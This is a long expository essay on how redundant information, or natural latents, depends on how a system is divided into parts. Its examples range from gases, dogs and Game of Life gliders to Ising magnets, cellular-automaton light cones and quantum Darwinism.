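The result of the construction depends on which variable one starts with, so it does not reveal hidden sources. Starting with X2 gives a different independent pair, and starting with a mixture of X1 and X2 gives a partner independent of that mixture. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it "absurd" that independence alone would let any observed variable count as an independent component. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that without restrictions on the mixing there are always infinitely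 many solutions. Forré explains that one way to generate them is to apply a volume-preserving map to the cube, which leaves the points evenly spread but changes what each axis measures.

Running the construction backwards maps the cube to any other distribution over the same number of variables, provided its density is positive everywhere. A hundred independent variables can therefore be turned into a hundred almost perfect copies of one another, and vice versa. If every invertible change of variables were acceptable, we could give all such systems the same amount of redundancy, or any amount we liked.

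Researchers recover uniqueness by using more than the distribution of a single observation. Hyvärinen and colleagues review results for time series, where the sources must be independent of each other at different times as well as at the same time. Under technical assumptions about how each source depends on its own past, this requirement determines the sources except for their order and a re-encoding of each.

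### Systems with finitely many states

A system with finitely many states offers less freedom, because relabelling the states cannot change the list of probabilities. The fair coin and its written record, which is wrong one time in ten, have four states between them. The record is right in two of these states, each with probability 0.45, and wrong in the other two, each with probability 0.05. Dividing this system into two two-valued parts means placing the four states in a two-by-two grid. There are three ways to do this, apart from swaps of rows and columns.

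| The two parts | Shared information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Coin and record | 0.531 |
| Coin and whether the record is right | 0 |
| Record and whether the record is right | 0 |

The parts can't always be made independent. If the four states have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the three grids give about 0.01, 0.03 and 0.12 bits of redundancy. The probabilities limit how much redundancy there can be, but they don't determine which grid to use, so they don't determine what is redundant.

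If all states are equally likely, no division into parts has any redundancy, provided that every combination of the parts' values corresponds to exactly one state. For example, a system with 64 equally likely states has an entropy of 6 bits. Dividing it into six two-valued parts, three four-valued parts or two eight-valued parts gives parts whose separate entropies also add up to 6 bits, so the total correlation is 0 and the parts are independent.

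Redundancy therefore requires some states to be more likely than others. A gear's speed is redundant across patches of metal because different patches are extremely unlikely to turn at different speeds. If every combination of atomic velocities were equally likely, we could learn nothing about the rest of the gear from one patch, however we chose the patches.

Even when the probabilities are uneven, a list of states and their probabilities doesn't specify which states have the same value of X1. Without that information, the list doesn't describe a coin and a record, or two particles. Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection therefore shows that redundancy requires given variables as well as probabilities. It doesn't settle whether there is a reason to choose some variables over others. A defender of the theory can look to the particles' locations and the forces between them for a reason to prefer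 positions to midpoint and separation.

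## What is redundant across atoms, regions of space, moments in time and repeated observations?

The temperature of a gas is redundant across regions of the gas but not across its molecules. Suppose the air in a sealed container is equally likely to be at 300 or 310 kelvin. Molecular speeds vary widely at either temperature, and the two distributions overlap almost completely, so one molecule's velocity provides only about 0.0003 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify the temperature. But a cube of the air about 160 nanometres across contains 100,000 molecules, and someone who knew all their velocities would pick the wrong temperature less than once in a billion attempts.

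When an ideal gas is divided into single molecules, its temperature satisfies mediation and weak redundancy but not strong redundancy. Mediation holds because the molecules' velocities are independent given the temperature. Weak redundancy holds because leaving out one molecule barely changes the temperature estimate.

Redundancy also depends on which regions one includes. Suppose a piston slides freely inside a cylinder, with hot gas on one side and cold gas on the other, and lets no heat through. It moves until the pressures are equal. Pressure is then redundant across regions on both sides, while temperature is redundant only within each side. If someone then clamps the piston and lets heat through it, the temperatures become equal and the pressures become unequal.

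### Pieces of a dog

Animals are less uniform than gases, so what a part contains can matter more than its size. Thane Ruthenis observes in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) that a head, a paw or a DNA molecule is enough to identify a dog, but a single atom is not. Biologists can usually tell a dog from a cat by a stretch of DNA about 650 letters long, which contains roughly 40,000 atoms. They could not do so from 40,000 atoms of water from the dog's stomach.

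Dividing the dog into equal cubes breaks strong redundancy if even one cube contains only water, because every cube has to be enough to identify the species. Ruthenis instead uses recognisable features as the parts, such as skull shape, DNA and bark. Any of these is enough to identify the species, and Ruthenis argues that they are independent of one another once the species is known. This is only roughly true, because small dogs have small skulls and high-pitched barks. A summary that made the features fully independent would have to include the dog's size as well as its species.

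This choice of parts relies on earlier concepts, since someone has to identify skulls and DNA molecules before using them to find dogs. Ruthenis treats these features as natural latents over smaller parts, which may themselves be latents over even smaller parts. The sequence must start with variables that the theory takes as given.

A single feature is enough to identify a dog only if the alternatives are ordinary animals. Ruthenis points out that a dog's head might belong to a statue or a laboratory-made chimera. If such things were common, an observer would have to check most of the body to be sure it was a dog, and the same parts would no longer be redundant.

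### From one moment to the next

The parts of a system can also be its states at different times. If a gas is isolated from its surroundings, its total energy will be the same in an hour, but measuring its individual molecules now won't help predict where they will be then.

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* explains the difference. Successive snapshots of the gas form a chain, in which each snapshot depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it. Information about the first snapshot can't increase along the chain and can't fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, each step preserves almost all the remaining information. Wentworth proves that a step preserves information perfectly only if some quantity computed from one snapshot always equals a quantity computed from the next. For a gas in a closed box, these quantities include the energy, the number of molecules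 and the volume. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such quantities in other systems.

Information can also last when no individual carrier is reliable. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an old one, throws the old one away, and then does the same with every new string. Each cut adds an independent error. After ten rounds there are 1,024 strings, and a typical string differs from the original by about 3.2 times the error of one cut. Their average length differs from the original by only about the error of one cut, and further rounds hardly change it. The average length is therefore redundant across later rounds if each part is a whole round of strings, but not if each part is one string.

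Which information about a gas lasts over time depends on how precisely the snapshots describe it. If the molecules followed Newton's laws exactly and nothing outside disturbed them, the complete state at one time would determine the complete state at every other time. Every detail would be redundant across exact snapshots, and the natural latent would be the entire state.

*maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* explains why real measurements give a different result. Collisions magnify small errors, so the leading digits of a molecule's later position depend on ever more remote digits of the initial conditions, which nobody has measured. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disk after 12 bounces. Molecules in air travel about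 200 times their own diameter between collisions, so errors grow much faster. Someone who knew their positions to within a billionth of a diameter would lose track of them after about four collisions each, in less than a billionth of a second.

The lost details survive only in the relation between the digits one can measure and those one can't, so a partial description does little to recover them. The same essay considers a function that assigns a random output bit to every combination of a million input bits. Someone who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits still has less than a trillionth of a bit of information about the output. The gas's energy is an exception, because a small error in its value today is still a small error tomorrow.

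What is redundant across an object's regions can differ from what is redundant across moments in time. Any one plank of a swinging gate shows how far open the gate is at that instant. The gate's shape stays the same from day to day, but its angle can change.

### The past and the future as two parts

Computational mechanics, a branch of the physics of complex systems, divides a system into its entire past and its entire future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define a causal state as a set of histories that all give the same probabilities for everything that happens next. They prove that the past and the future are independent given the causal state, which is exact mediation, and that the causal state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore identify the causal state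 of an ideal gas near equilibrium with the combination of its pressure, volume and temperature.

A causal state need not be a natural latent, because the past always determines it but the future may not. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) gives an example called the random insertion process. With the probabilities used in the paper, the process is equivalent to a source that writes blocks of symbols without gaps. Half of the blocks are 11, a quarter are 001 and a quarter are 011.

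The process has three causal states. Either a new block is about to start, or the source has produced only the opening 0 of a three-symbol block, or one symbol is left in the current block. Specifying the state takes 1.5219 bits, but the past and the future share only 1.2464 bits.

The difference of about 0.28 bits arises when the next two symbols are 11 and a new block starts after them. The 11 could be a complete block or the end of 011. Someone who has seen the past can tell which, but the future is the same in both cases. This difference is called the crypticity of the process, and *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011) describes it as information that one needs for prediction now but must erase later.

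The future reveals one feature of the causal state with certainty, namely whether one symbol is left in the current block. The number of 1s before the next 0 is odd if one symbol is left and even otherwise. This feature is therefore exactly redundant across past and future. It carries 0.97 bits and leaves 0.28 bits of the dependence between them unexplained. Nothing else is exactly redundant, so the process has no exact natural latent.

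Reversing the definition gives reverse causal states, which group futures by what they imply about the past. James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2017) prove in *Trimming the Independent Fat* that replacing the past with its causal state and the future with its reverse causal state leaves the shared information unchanged. If an exact natural latent exists, it carries the same information as each of these states. In the block example, the two states differ because the causal state includes details that only the past reveals, and the reverse causal state includes details that only the future reveals.

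### A pattern that moves

Some patterns don't stay in any fixed part of a system for long. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update at once in steps called generations. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a group of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four generations, shifted one cell diagonally.

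If each part is the history of one fixed cell, the glider's shape is not redundant. Most cells are dead throughout, and a cell in the glider's path is alive for only a few generations. A fixed window of five by five cells doesn't help, because a glider that starts in the middle has left it after 16 generations. But a window that moves one cell diagonally every four generations contains the same pattern after each move, so the shape is redundant across these moving windows.

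Ruthenis, in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (2025), calls the glider a "virtual object" that drifts across the cells. Placing the windows requires knowing where the glider is going. Windows that follow a glider would leave behind a block, a square of four live cells that never moves. One commenter on the essay suggests marking every cell that changes during 1,000 generations, which finds at least the trail of a lone glider. This requires no prior knowledge of gliders, but it could mark most of the cells on a crowded grid.

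Changing variables removed the redundancy in the earlier example of two particles, but it makes the redundancy visible for a lone glider. Each snapshot can be described by the centre of the live cells and the pattern around that centre. The centre moves, while the pattern repeats every four generations.

Causal states can be used to track the glider without specifying it in advance. According to *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, each cell can have its own causal state, which is the least information about the past needed to predict the future at that point as well as possible. If a glider is about to reach a cell, that cell's causal state must contain information about the glider, wherever the cell is on the grid.

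### Repeated observations

Repeated observations, such as flips of one coin or examinations of many dogs, can be far apart in space and time. They share information because of a symmetry called exchangeability, which means reordering the observations doesn't change the probability of the sequence. For three coin flips, this makes HHT as likely as HTH or THH.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proved in the 1930s that any endless exchangeable sequence of heads and tails behaves as if someone had drawn a bias θ at random and then kept flipping a coin with that bias:

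P(x1, ..., xn) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dF(θ)

Here k is the number of heads in the first n flips, and F is the probability distribution of θ. The theorem derives a latent from a symmetry in the predictions. The flips are independent given θ, so mediation is exact. Because θ is also the long-run fraction of heads, one can compute it from either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered flips alone. θ is therefore an exact natural latent over those two parts. In a finite sequence, each part gives only an estimate of θ, as with the earlier blocks of coin flips.

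A finite sequence can be exchangeable without having such a latent. If someone shuffles a red card and a black card and then turns them over one at a time, the two orders are equally likely. But the cards always have opposite colours, which independent draws with a common bias could not guarantee.

To use the theorem, one has to decide what counts as one observation. Puppies from the same litter resemble each other more than unrelated puppies do, so in a list of dogs arranged by litter, swapping two dogs from different litters can change the probability of the list. Individual dogs are then not exchangeable, though whole litters might be. The choice of which animals to list also matters, because including wolves and foxes would change the shared latent from the traits of dogs to those of a wider family.

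Clustering algorithms can learn what dogs are without anyone labeling the dogs first, which avoids the apparent circularity of learning what dogs are from a list of dogs. They start with rough groups, work out the typical traits of each group, move every animal to the group it most resembles, and repeat until the groups stop changing. They still need separate animals and a list of traits to compare.

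The choice of observation also determines whether the redundant information is one cat's genome or the traits of cats in general. A cat's genome is redundant across its cells, because almost any cell with a nucleus contains nearly all of the genome's roughly 2.5 billion letters. Mature red blood cells have no nucleus, so the genome isn't strongly redundant if every cell counts as a part. The traits of cats are redundant across individual cats. Almost any cat has retractable claws, but someone who saw only a tailless Manx would be misled about whether cats usually have tails. To learn how common tails are from a single part, each part has to be a large group of cats.

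### Levels and rivals

| System | Parts | Redundant information |
|---|---|---|
| Gas near equilibrium | Single molecules | Temperature, but only weakly |
| Gas near equilibrium | Well-separated regions | Temperature and pressure |
| Isolated gas | Imprecise snapshots at different times | Energy, number of molecules, volume |
| Isolated gas under Newton's laws | Exact snapshots at different times | The complete state |
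| Dog, among ordinary animals | Skull, DNA, bark | Its species |
| Source writing 11, 001 and 011 | Past and future | Whether one symbol of the block is left |
| Grid with one glider | Windows that move with it | Its shape |
| Endless exchangeable coin flips | Odd and even flips | The bias |
| One cat | Cells with a nucleus | That cat's genome |
| All cats | Large groups of cats | The traits of cats |

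Two answers describe compatible levels if the parts in one division lie inside the parts of the other. Cells lie inside cats, so a single model can use the traits of cats to explain what different cats share, and each cat's genome to explain what its own cells share beyond that. Descriptions of a gas can fit together in a similar way. Shalizi and Moore compare thermodynamics, which describes the gas as a whole, with hydrodynamics, which gives local densities and is much finer. Physicists can generally get the thermodynamic description from the hydrodynamic one by adding up the local quantities.

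Two divisions give conflicting answers if they cut across each other. Suppose we take two cells from each of two cats, and every cell carries 1 bit shared by all cats and 1 bit specific to its own cat. If each part consists of one cat's cells, the natural latent is the shared bit. If each part instead contains one cell from each cat, both parts hold all 3 bits, so the natural latent is all 3. Whether a cat's own bit belongs in the summary therefore depends on the division. Splitting the system into four separate cells doesn't settle the question, because those parts have no exact natural latent.

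Dividing a system by place can also give different redundant information from dividing it by time. Suppose thermometers in every corner of a room record its temperature on a series of days, and the temperatures on different days are unrelated. If each part is one corner's record of the whole period, the list of daily temperatures is redundant. If each part is one day's readings from all the corners, nothing is redundant. Physical closeness is a reason to reject parts that combine cells from two distant cats, but it isn't enough to choose between dividing the readings by corner and by day, since one corner's readings are close together in space and one day's readings are close together in time.

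## Does the locality of physical interaction pick out the right parts?

Wentworth answers the particle objection by arguing that the locality of physics gives a strongly preferred way to divide a system into parts, since each piece of the world interacts directly only with what is near it in space and time. On this view, it makes no sense to use a part that mixes the states of five distant patches, and an agent wouldn't normally sense such a mixture.

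There are still many ways to describe the inside of each patch. Wentworth considers this harmless because re-encoding a single part doesn't change which information is redundant. Wentworth proposes resampling small groups of variables together to also cover mixtures of a few neighbouring variables. This would also stop resampling from preserving details shared only by two atoms that move in lockstep.

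A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post argues that physics partly determines how an agent divides the world into parts, because the agent is in the world and its sensors and actuators each occupy a particular place. The commenter pictures each part as a "voxel" of spacetime, like a pixel with depth and duration, but grants that the voxels could be larger or smaller, or longer in some directions than in others.

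The argument from sensors is weaker than it looks, because a sensor in one place can give a reading that depends on many places. Without a lens, light from every part of a room falls on every point of a photographic plate, so each point records a mixture of the whole room. Each number an MRI scanner records mixes signals from an entire slice of the body, and a computer separates them afterwards. Eyes have lenses, and the scanner ends up producing a picture, so agents seem to find separating places worth the effort. This is evidence that local parts are useful, though local sensors alone don't guarantee them.

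### How information reaches distant variables

The formal support for locality starts from a graph in which each variable is a point and lines join the variables that interact directly. A distribution factors over the graph if it is a product of terms that each involve only variables joined to one another. When it does, any two regions completely separated by a layer of variables are independent given that layer, meaning that once the layer's values are known, one region provides no further information about the other.

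*The Telephone Theorem* applies this to measuring a toaster's temperature from across the room. The air around the toaster forms nested shells, and information about the toaster reaches each shell only through the shell inside it. Random air currents destroy some of this information because no later shell can remove the error they add, whereas one can correct for a steady drop in temperature from shell to shell. As with successive snapshots of a gas, the information that lasts is whatever passes almost perfectly from each shell to the next. It is redundant across shells because one can compute it from any distant one.

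The theorem requires a starting point and a sequence of layers, and a different sequence might carry a different summary. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses resampling to remove this dependence on the choice of layers. If each of many non-overlapping layers exactly determines some quantity, resampling one variable leaves that quantity unchanged, because it changes at most one layer and the others still determine the quantity. Resampling therefore preserves whatever any sequence of layers carries to great distances. Given everything that resampling preserves, distant variables should be independent, whichever layers one chooses.

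This would be a substantial gain, because one summary would work for every choice of nested layers. But a layer can be enormous, and a quantity that is redundant across shells of air may not be readable from a small patch of one shell. Similarly, in the previous section's example, a whole round of strings gave the average length, but a single string did not.

### Proofs and sketches

The first step of the Telephone Theorem, that information about the starting point must level off, is standard. Wentworth's proof of the rest assumed that the information stops falling at some layer. Chan, Lang and Jenner later wrote out a version in which it only approaches its limit, and showed that what successive layers imply about the starting point converges. One commenter on the original essay found the mathematics close to tautological, since it amounts to saying that one can't keep losing information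 forever. The limit can be zero, in which case no information about the starting point reaches distant layers.

The resampling version is a sketch. Wentworth was aiming for "physics-level rigor" and expected subtle errors. He first claims that resampling preserves locality, so that the final state, given the initial one, factors over the same graph. He gets this from the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which normally requires every combination of values to have a nonzero probability. As Wentworth and Lorell note in another context, exact natural latents depend on some combinations being impossible. A quantity that resampling preserves perfectly also makes some combinations impossible, because the final state can't have a different value of that quantity from the initial one. The theorem's usual conditions therefore don't hold, and this step needs a separate argument. Whether the number of variables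 or the number of redraws goes to infinity first is unresolved here too. Wentworth also doesn't show that the preserved information is small enough to be a useful summary.

Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem*, from May 2023, avoids infinite limits. Resampling now proceeds in rounds, and each round redraws some variables, no two of them neighbours, using only the values next to them. After T rounds, any regions at least 2T steps apart are exactly independent given the initial state. The influence of a random draw spreads at most one step per round, so within T rounds no draw can affect more than one of these regions.

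This theorem has a proof, but the latent it supplies is the complete initial state, which mediates between distant regions but is too detailed to be a summary because it is as detailed as the system itself. Wentworth then keeps only what the initial state implies about the final one and approximates that. The essay calls one such approximation "extremely sketchy". A commenter objected that the boundaries of the regions can be drawn anywhere, so the summary might depend on them. Wentworth replied that he hoped or expected different boundaries to give approximately the same summary if T is large enough.

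### Centres of mass and other mixtures

Jenner was not convinced that locality excludes every reasonable mixture. Physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. The centre of mass depends on every particle, however far apart they are.

Wentworth's argument needs closeness in space as well as sparse interactions, because a variable that combines many particles' positions can have fewer direct interactions than the positions themselves. Such a variable does sometimes interact with many others. If 1,000 particles bounce around in a box, every collision with a wall involves their centre of mass, because the force from the wall depends on a particle's position, which is the centre of mass plus that particle's displacement from it. But if nothing outside acts on the particles, the centre of mass moves independently of everything else,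 so it interacts with fewer variables than any particle's position does. A row of balls joined by ideal springs is a more extreme case. Its vibrations are combinations of modes, each involving every ball, and the modes don't affect one another. A search for variables with few direct interactions would therefore choose the modes over the positions.

A better answer is that the centre of mass belongs in the theory as a latent variable. If the particles travel together as a swarm, any large group of them is enough to estimate roughly where the swarm is, and the displacements are the remaining details. Jenner's description then looks like the result of applying the theory to the positions. This explains why physicists find the description useful, but it doesn't give someone who has only the centre of mass and the displacements a reason to start from positions.

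Jenner also objected that overlapping local changes, such as rotations of two variables at a time, can add up to a global one. For example, given the positions of 1,000 particles of equal mass in a row, we can add the first position to the second, then add that sum to the third, and so on. Each step mixes only two neighbouring variables and can be undone by subtraction. After 999 steps, the last variable is the sum of all the positions, which is 1,000 times the centre of mass. A rule that permits any series of local changes therefore also permits the global mixture it was meant to exclude.

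The rule needs a limit on how far mixing can spread. If each variable mixes with at most one neighbour per round, then after three rounds a new variable depends on at most six neighbouring old ones. A block of several thousand new variables then reveals everything that a slightly smaller old block did, and nothing that a slightly larger one didn't. Mixing near the edges could still make adjacent blocks share details, so the blocks should have gaps between them. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows gaps. In their gas example, the parts are two separated regions, and the rest of the gas must reveal nothing about the redundant latent that each region doesn't already reveal. Wentworth's claim about harmless local freedom holds up well if mixing is limited and the blocks are much larger than that limit, but the limit and the block size are further choices.

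Jenner's remaining doubt concerned finite systems. Wentworth's repair can fail there even if resampling discards more variables at a time than any local change mixes. Suppose four slips of paper record one coin flip, and resampling discards three at a time. One slip always remains, so the outcome survives. If we replace the second slip with a note of whether it matches the first, the change involves only two variables. But the note will always record a match, so only the other three slips reveal the outcome, and resampling can now lose it by discarding all three at once.

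With 1,000 slips, the same change would do no harm, because 500 records would remain even if half the slips became notes. The argument works best in an infinite system with infinitely many records, because no finite number of such changes matters there. Strong redundancy is more fragile, because one uninformative note breaks it however many slips there are. Treating each pair of slips as one part restores it, since the change then happens inside a part.

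Chan, Lang and Jenner observe that a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but that noise would erase information about it long before that information reached another galaxy. A theorem about what survives through infinitely many layers would therefore not select the gear's speed. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem avoids infinite limits, but it uses locality only as a reason to expect two agents to agree on the parts.

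### What closeness leaves open

Locality determines which variables are neighbours, but dividing the system into parts also requires choosing the parts' size and shape and deciding whether they move.

Some divisions separate things that are in the same place. The comment about voxels came up in a discussion of three boxes of donuts. All three boxes have the same ratio of big donuts to small ones, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. Suppose each box holds enough donuts to reveal both of its ratios. If each box is a part, there is no natural latent, because the first two boxes are still dependent given the size ratio, and the third box doesn't reveal their flavour ratio. Another commenter suggested recording size and flavour separately. The size ratio is then a natural latent over the three size records, and the flavour ratio is one over the first two flavour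 records. Locality gives no reason to choose this division, since a donut's size and flavour belong to the same patch of space.

Other concepts need parts that are far apart. To learn what pencils have in common, one compares pencils in different places and ignores nearly everything between them. The local structure of physics doesn't pick out those parts. In a comment on *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Lang asked where such variables come from, since each one is already a high-level object. Wentworth's essay suggests that recognising pencils calls for a version of the idea that doesn't rely on locality. Another commenter gave "it is nighttime" as an example of information that is useful in a model but has no real location.

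### Blocks of magnets

Physicists who study magnets have a well-developed method for testing how much the size of the parts matters. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed treating a block of neighbouring atomic magnets as a single larger magnet, or block spin, and working out how the blocks influence one another. Repeating this with ever larger blocks is a form of renormalisation, the study of how a system's description changes with scale. In the simplest model, each magnet points up or down, and neighbours tend to point the same way.

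Suppose 1,000 such magnets form a chain, up and down are equally likely, and neighbours agree 95% of the time. Two touching blocks share 0.71 bits, however long they are, because all the dependence passes through the two magnets at the border. The total correlation is 0.71 bits times the number of borders.

| Parts | Total correlation (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 single magnets | 713 |
| 10 blocks of 100 | 6.4 |
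| 2 blocks of 500 | 0.71 |

The amount of dependence therefore changes a thousandfold with the grain. But at any grain, almost no information is redundant across distant parts of the chain. Two blocks of any length share only 0.09 bits if nine magnets separate them, and less than a billionth of a bit if 99 do. Renormalisation gives the same answer. Keeping only every tenth magnet produces another chain of the same kind, in which neighbours agree 67% of the time. Repeating the step produces a chain that is practically indistinguishable from a series of coin flips.

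In a very large flat sheet of magnets, by contrast, most of the magnets can point the same way. This happens below a critical temperature, and at about 12% below it, roughly 96% of the magnets are aligned. Observing a single magnet then leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the majority direction, while observing a large block leaves almost none. Blocks of 10,000 magnets and blocks of a million would both show the same direction, so a rough choice of block size is good enough. Well above the critical temperature, large blocks are nearly independent of one another, and again their exact size hardly matters.

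At the critical temperature, patches of agreement exist at every scale, and neighbouring large blocks agree about equally often whatever their size. Larger blocks average out the patches that smaller ones share, so the summary changes with block size. Some results still don't depend on the blocks. For example, as the sheet warms towards the critical temperature, the excess of magnets pointing one way shrinks as the eighth root of the remaining temperature difference, and physicists can study that exponent using blocks of different sizes.

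The strength of the interaction between blocks depends on their size and on the rule for giving each block a direction. In a sheet, blocks generally also interact directly with blocks beyond their nearest neighbours, even if the original magnets did not. The graph of neighbours that was supposed to guide the choice of parts therefore changes somewhat with block size.

### Light cones as parts

Special relativity makes it difficult to divide a system into moments, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. They agree, however, about which events could have influenced which others. An event's past light cone contains everything that could have influenced it, and its future light cone contains everything it could influence.

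Shalizi used light cones in 2003 to define local causal states, the cell-by-cell causal states that can track a glider. In a row of cells where each cell is updated from its own value and those of its two neighbours, a cell's past light cone contains the cell itself, the three cells one step earlier that could have affected it, the five cells two steps earlier, and so on. Its future light cone widens in the same way forward in time. *Spacetime Symmetries, Invariant Sets, and Additive Subdynamics of Cellular Automata* (2018) places the present cell in the past cone only, so the two cones don't overlap.

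In *Spacetime Autoencoders Using Local Causal States* (2020), two past cones belong to the same local causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything in the future cone. A local causal state, like an ordinary one, mediates exactly between its past and its future but need not be a natural latent.

Physics determines more of a light cone's shape than a cube's. According to *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (2018), light cones are a natural choice when the same local rule applies everywhere and information travels at a finite speed. That speed determines how fast the cones widen, and constructing them doesn't require knowing the equations of motion.

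But the cones of different cells overlap, so they don't form a single division of the system. If the past cones reach back ten steps, each contains 121 cells, and the cones of two adjacent cells share 110 of them. Each cell has its own pair of parts, a past cone and a future cone, and the state at that cell summarises only the information that its past cone contains about its future cone.

The cones can also miss information that the whole row preserves. In a system called Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 101 cells form a ring and start with random values. Each row determines the next, and successive rows share 100 bits, no matter how long the system runs. Yet *Algebraic Theory of Patterns as Generalized Symmetries* (2022) finds only one local causal state, so a cell's past cone gives no information about its future cone. This is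 because every future cell also depends on cells outside the past cone, whose random values mask any information the past cone could have given. Nearly all the information is therefore redundant from one moment to the next when the parts are whole rows, but none is when the parts are light cones, although the rule is local in both cases.

The same paper describes the future light cone as a choice that earlier work had assumed was natural. It also shows that the single state can't be used to generate Rule 90's patterns, because it leaves out how neighbouring cells must fit together.

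In practice, researchers have more to decide. *DisCo* (2019), a method for finding structures in fluid flows and similar data, requires users to set how fast information travels and how far the past and future cones extend. Measurements of a fluid never repeat exactly, so the method also groups similar cones, which requires a measure of similarity.

Users must also decide whether the cones should follow the fluid. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) discusses Lagrangian light cones, which track moving fluid instead of fixed points in space. Local causal states built from them agree well with the structures that specialised methods find, and they change at transport barriers, the boundaries between bodies of fluid moving differently. Descriptions that follow the fluid and descriptions that stay at fixed points are both local, but someone who wants to know where a patch of warm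 water is going has reason to follow the water, while someone who wants to know how warm the harbour will be has reason to stay at the harbour.

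## How does redundancy in quantum physics depend on how the environment is divided?

Quantum Darwinism is a theory of why people agree about the objects around them, even though they are made of quantum parts. Measuring a quantum system usually disturbs it, so if two people measured the same atom in turn, the second might not find what the first did. Wojciech Zurek's *Quantum Darwinism and Envariance* points out that people hardly ever measure an object directly. They see a chair by catching a small fraction of the light that bounces off it. The rest of the light carries more copies of the same information, so other people can learn where the chair is from other portions of the light, without disturbing the chair.

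The light is part of the chair's environment, and each portion of it an observer might catch is a fragment. A fact about the chair counts as objective if many separate fragments each reveal it. This is strong redundancy, with the fragments as the parts. The theory's name refers to natural selection because contact with the environment destroys most quantum states, and only those that survive can leave many copies.

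### Four records of one qubit

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Measuring it gives 0 or 1, but beforehand it can be in a superposition, written c0|0⟩ + c1|1⟩, which gives 0 with probability |c0|² and 1 with probability |c1|². A different measurement, with results called plus and minus, shows how a superposition differs from a bit whose value is merely unknown. If c0 and c1 are equal, the superposition gives plus every time, whereas a qubit that was already 0 or 1 would give plus only half the time. The two measurements are incompatible, meaning that when a qubit's result for one is certain, the two possible results for the other are equally likely.

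Measuring five qubits can give 32 combinations of results, from 00000 to 11111, and their joint state can be a superposition of any of these. A tensor product structure specifies how this state space divides into five qubits. It corresponds to the list of variables X1, ..., Xn in a classical system, and there are likewise infinitely many ways to choose it.

Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, uses five qubits to show how copying works. One qubit is the system, and the other four are the environment and start at 0. The system interacts with each of the four, flipping it if the system is 1 and leaving it alone if the system is 0. The five qubits end up in the state

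c0|00000⟩ + c1|11111⟩

Anyone who measures one environment qubit now learns whether the system is 0 or 1, and observers who measure different qubits always agree. None of them can learn anything about plus or minus.

To quantify what a fragment F reveals about the system S, physicists use quantum mutual information:

I(S:F) = H(S) + H(F) − H(S,F)

The formula has the same form as the classical one, but in quantum physics a whole can have less entropy than its parts. The joint state of the five qubits is completely known, so its entropy is 0, but if c0 and c1 are equal, each qubit on its own has an entropy of 1 bit. Fragments of one, two or three environment qubits then each share 1 bit with the system, and all four together share 2 bits. On a plot of shared information against fragment size, the values for one to three qubits form a plateau, which is the sign of redundancy because a larger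 fragment there reveals nothing new.

The second bit of information distinguishes plus from minus superpositions. According to *Complementarity of quantum discord and classically accessible information* (2013), only a measurement of the system together with its whole environment could detect this information. The world can therefore look classical even to observers who take the environment into account, as long as each makes only local measurements. Which measurements count as local depends on the tensor product structure, which specifies how the whole is divided into subsystems.

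*Quantum Darwinism in non-ideal environments* (Zwolak, Quan and Zurek, 2009) defines the redundancy Rδ as the largest number of separate fragments that each share more than (1 − δ)H(S) of information with the system, where δ is the fraction of the information that an observer is willing to miss. In the five-qubit state, Rδ is 4 however small δ is. In larger models, physicists usually calculate Rδ by dividing the size of the environment by the typical size of a fragment just large enough to meet this threshold.

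### The same state in other divisions

A different tensor product structure can remove all four records without changing the state. Suppose we define new qubits by running the copying interactions backwards. Each new environment qubit is then 0 if the corresponding old one matches the old system qubit, and 1 if it differs. In this state they always match, so in terms of the new qubits the state is (c0|0⟩ + c1|1⟩)|0000⟩, and the new system qubit shares no information with its environment.

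We can also re-divide only the environment. Suppose we keep the first environment qubit and replace each of the other three with a record of whether it matches the first. These records always show a match, so only the first qubit still carries information about the system, and Rδ falls from 4 to 1.

The table shows how many bits of information a fragment shares with the system when c0 and c1 are equal, averaged over all fragments of each size.

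| Division of the five-qubit state | 1 qubit | 2 qubits | 3 qubits | 4 qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original qubits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Three environment qubits replaced by notes | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| All copying undone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Division chosen at random, on average | 0.20 | 0.93 | 1.66 | 1.87 |

In the second row, a fragment shares 2 bits with the system if it contains the first environment qubit and nothing if it doesn't, so the average shared information rises in a straight line with fragment size and has no plateau. The states 0 and 1 are also no longer preferred, because measuring plus or minus on the first environment qubit predicts the system's plus or minus result as reliably as measuring 0 or 1 predicts its 0 or 1 result. Zurek calls this basis ambiguity, which the three other records ruled out under the original division.

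Changing how a system is divided can alter redundancy more for quantum states than for classical probabilities. In a classical system with finitely many states, the list of probabilities limits how much redundancy a change of variables can create or remove. A completely known quantum state has no such list, and Riedel (2016) observes in *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction* that without additional structure, every state in a state space is equivalent to every other. Five qubits in any completely known state can therefore be redivided so that four of the new qubits each hold a perfect record of the fifth, or so that none of them does.

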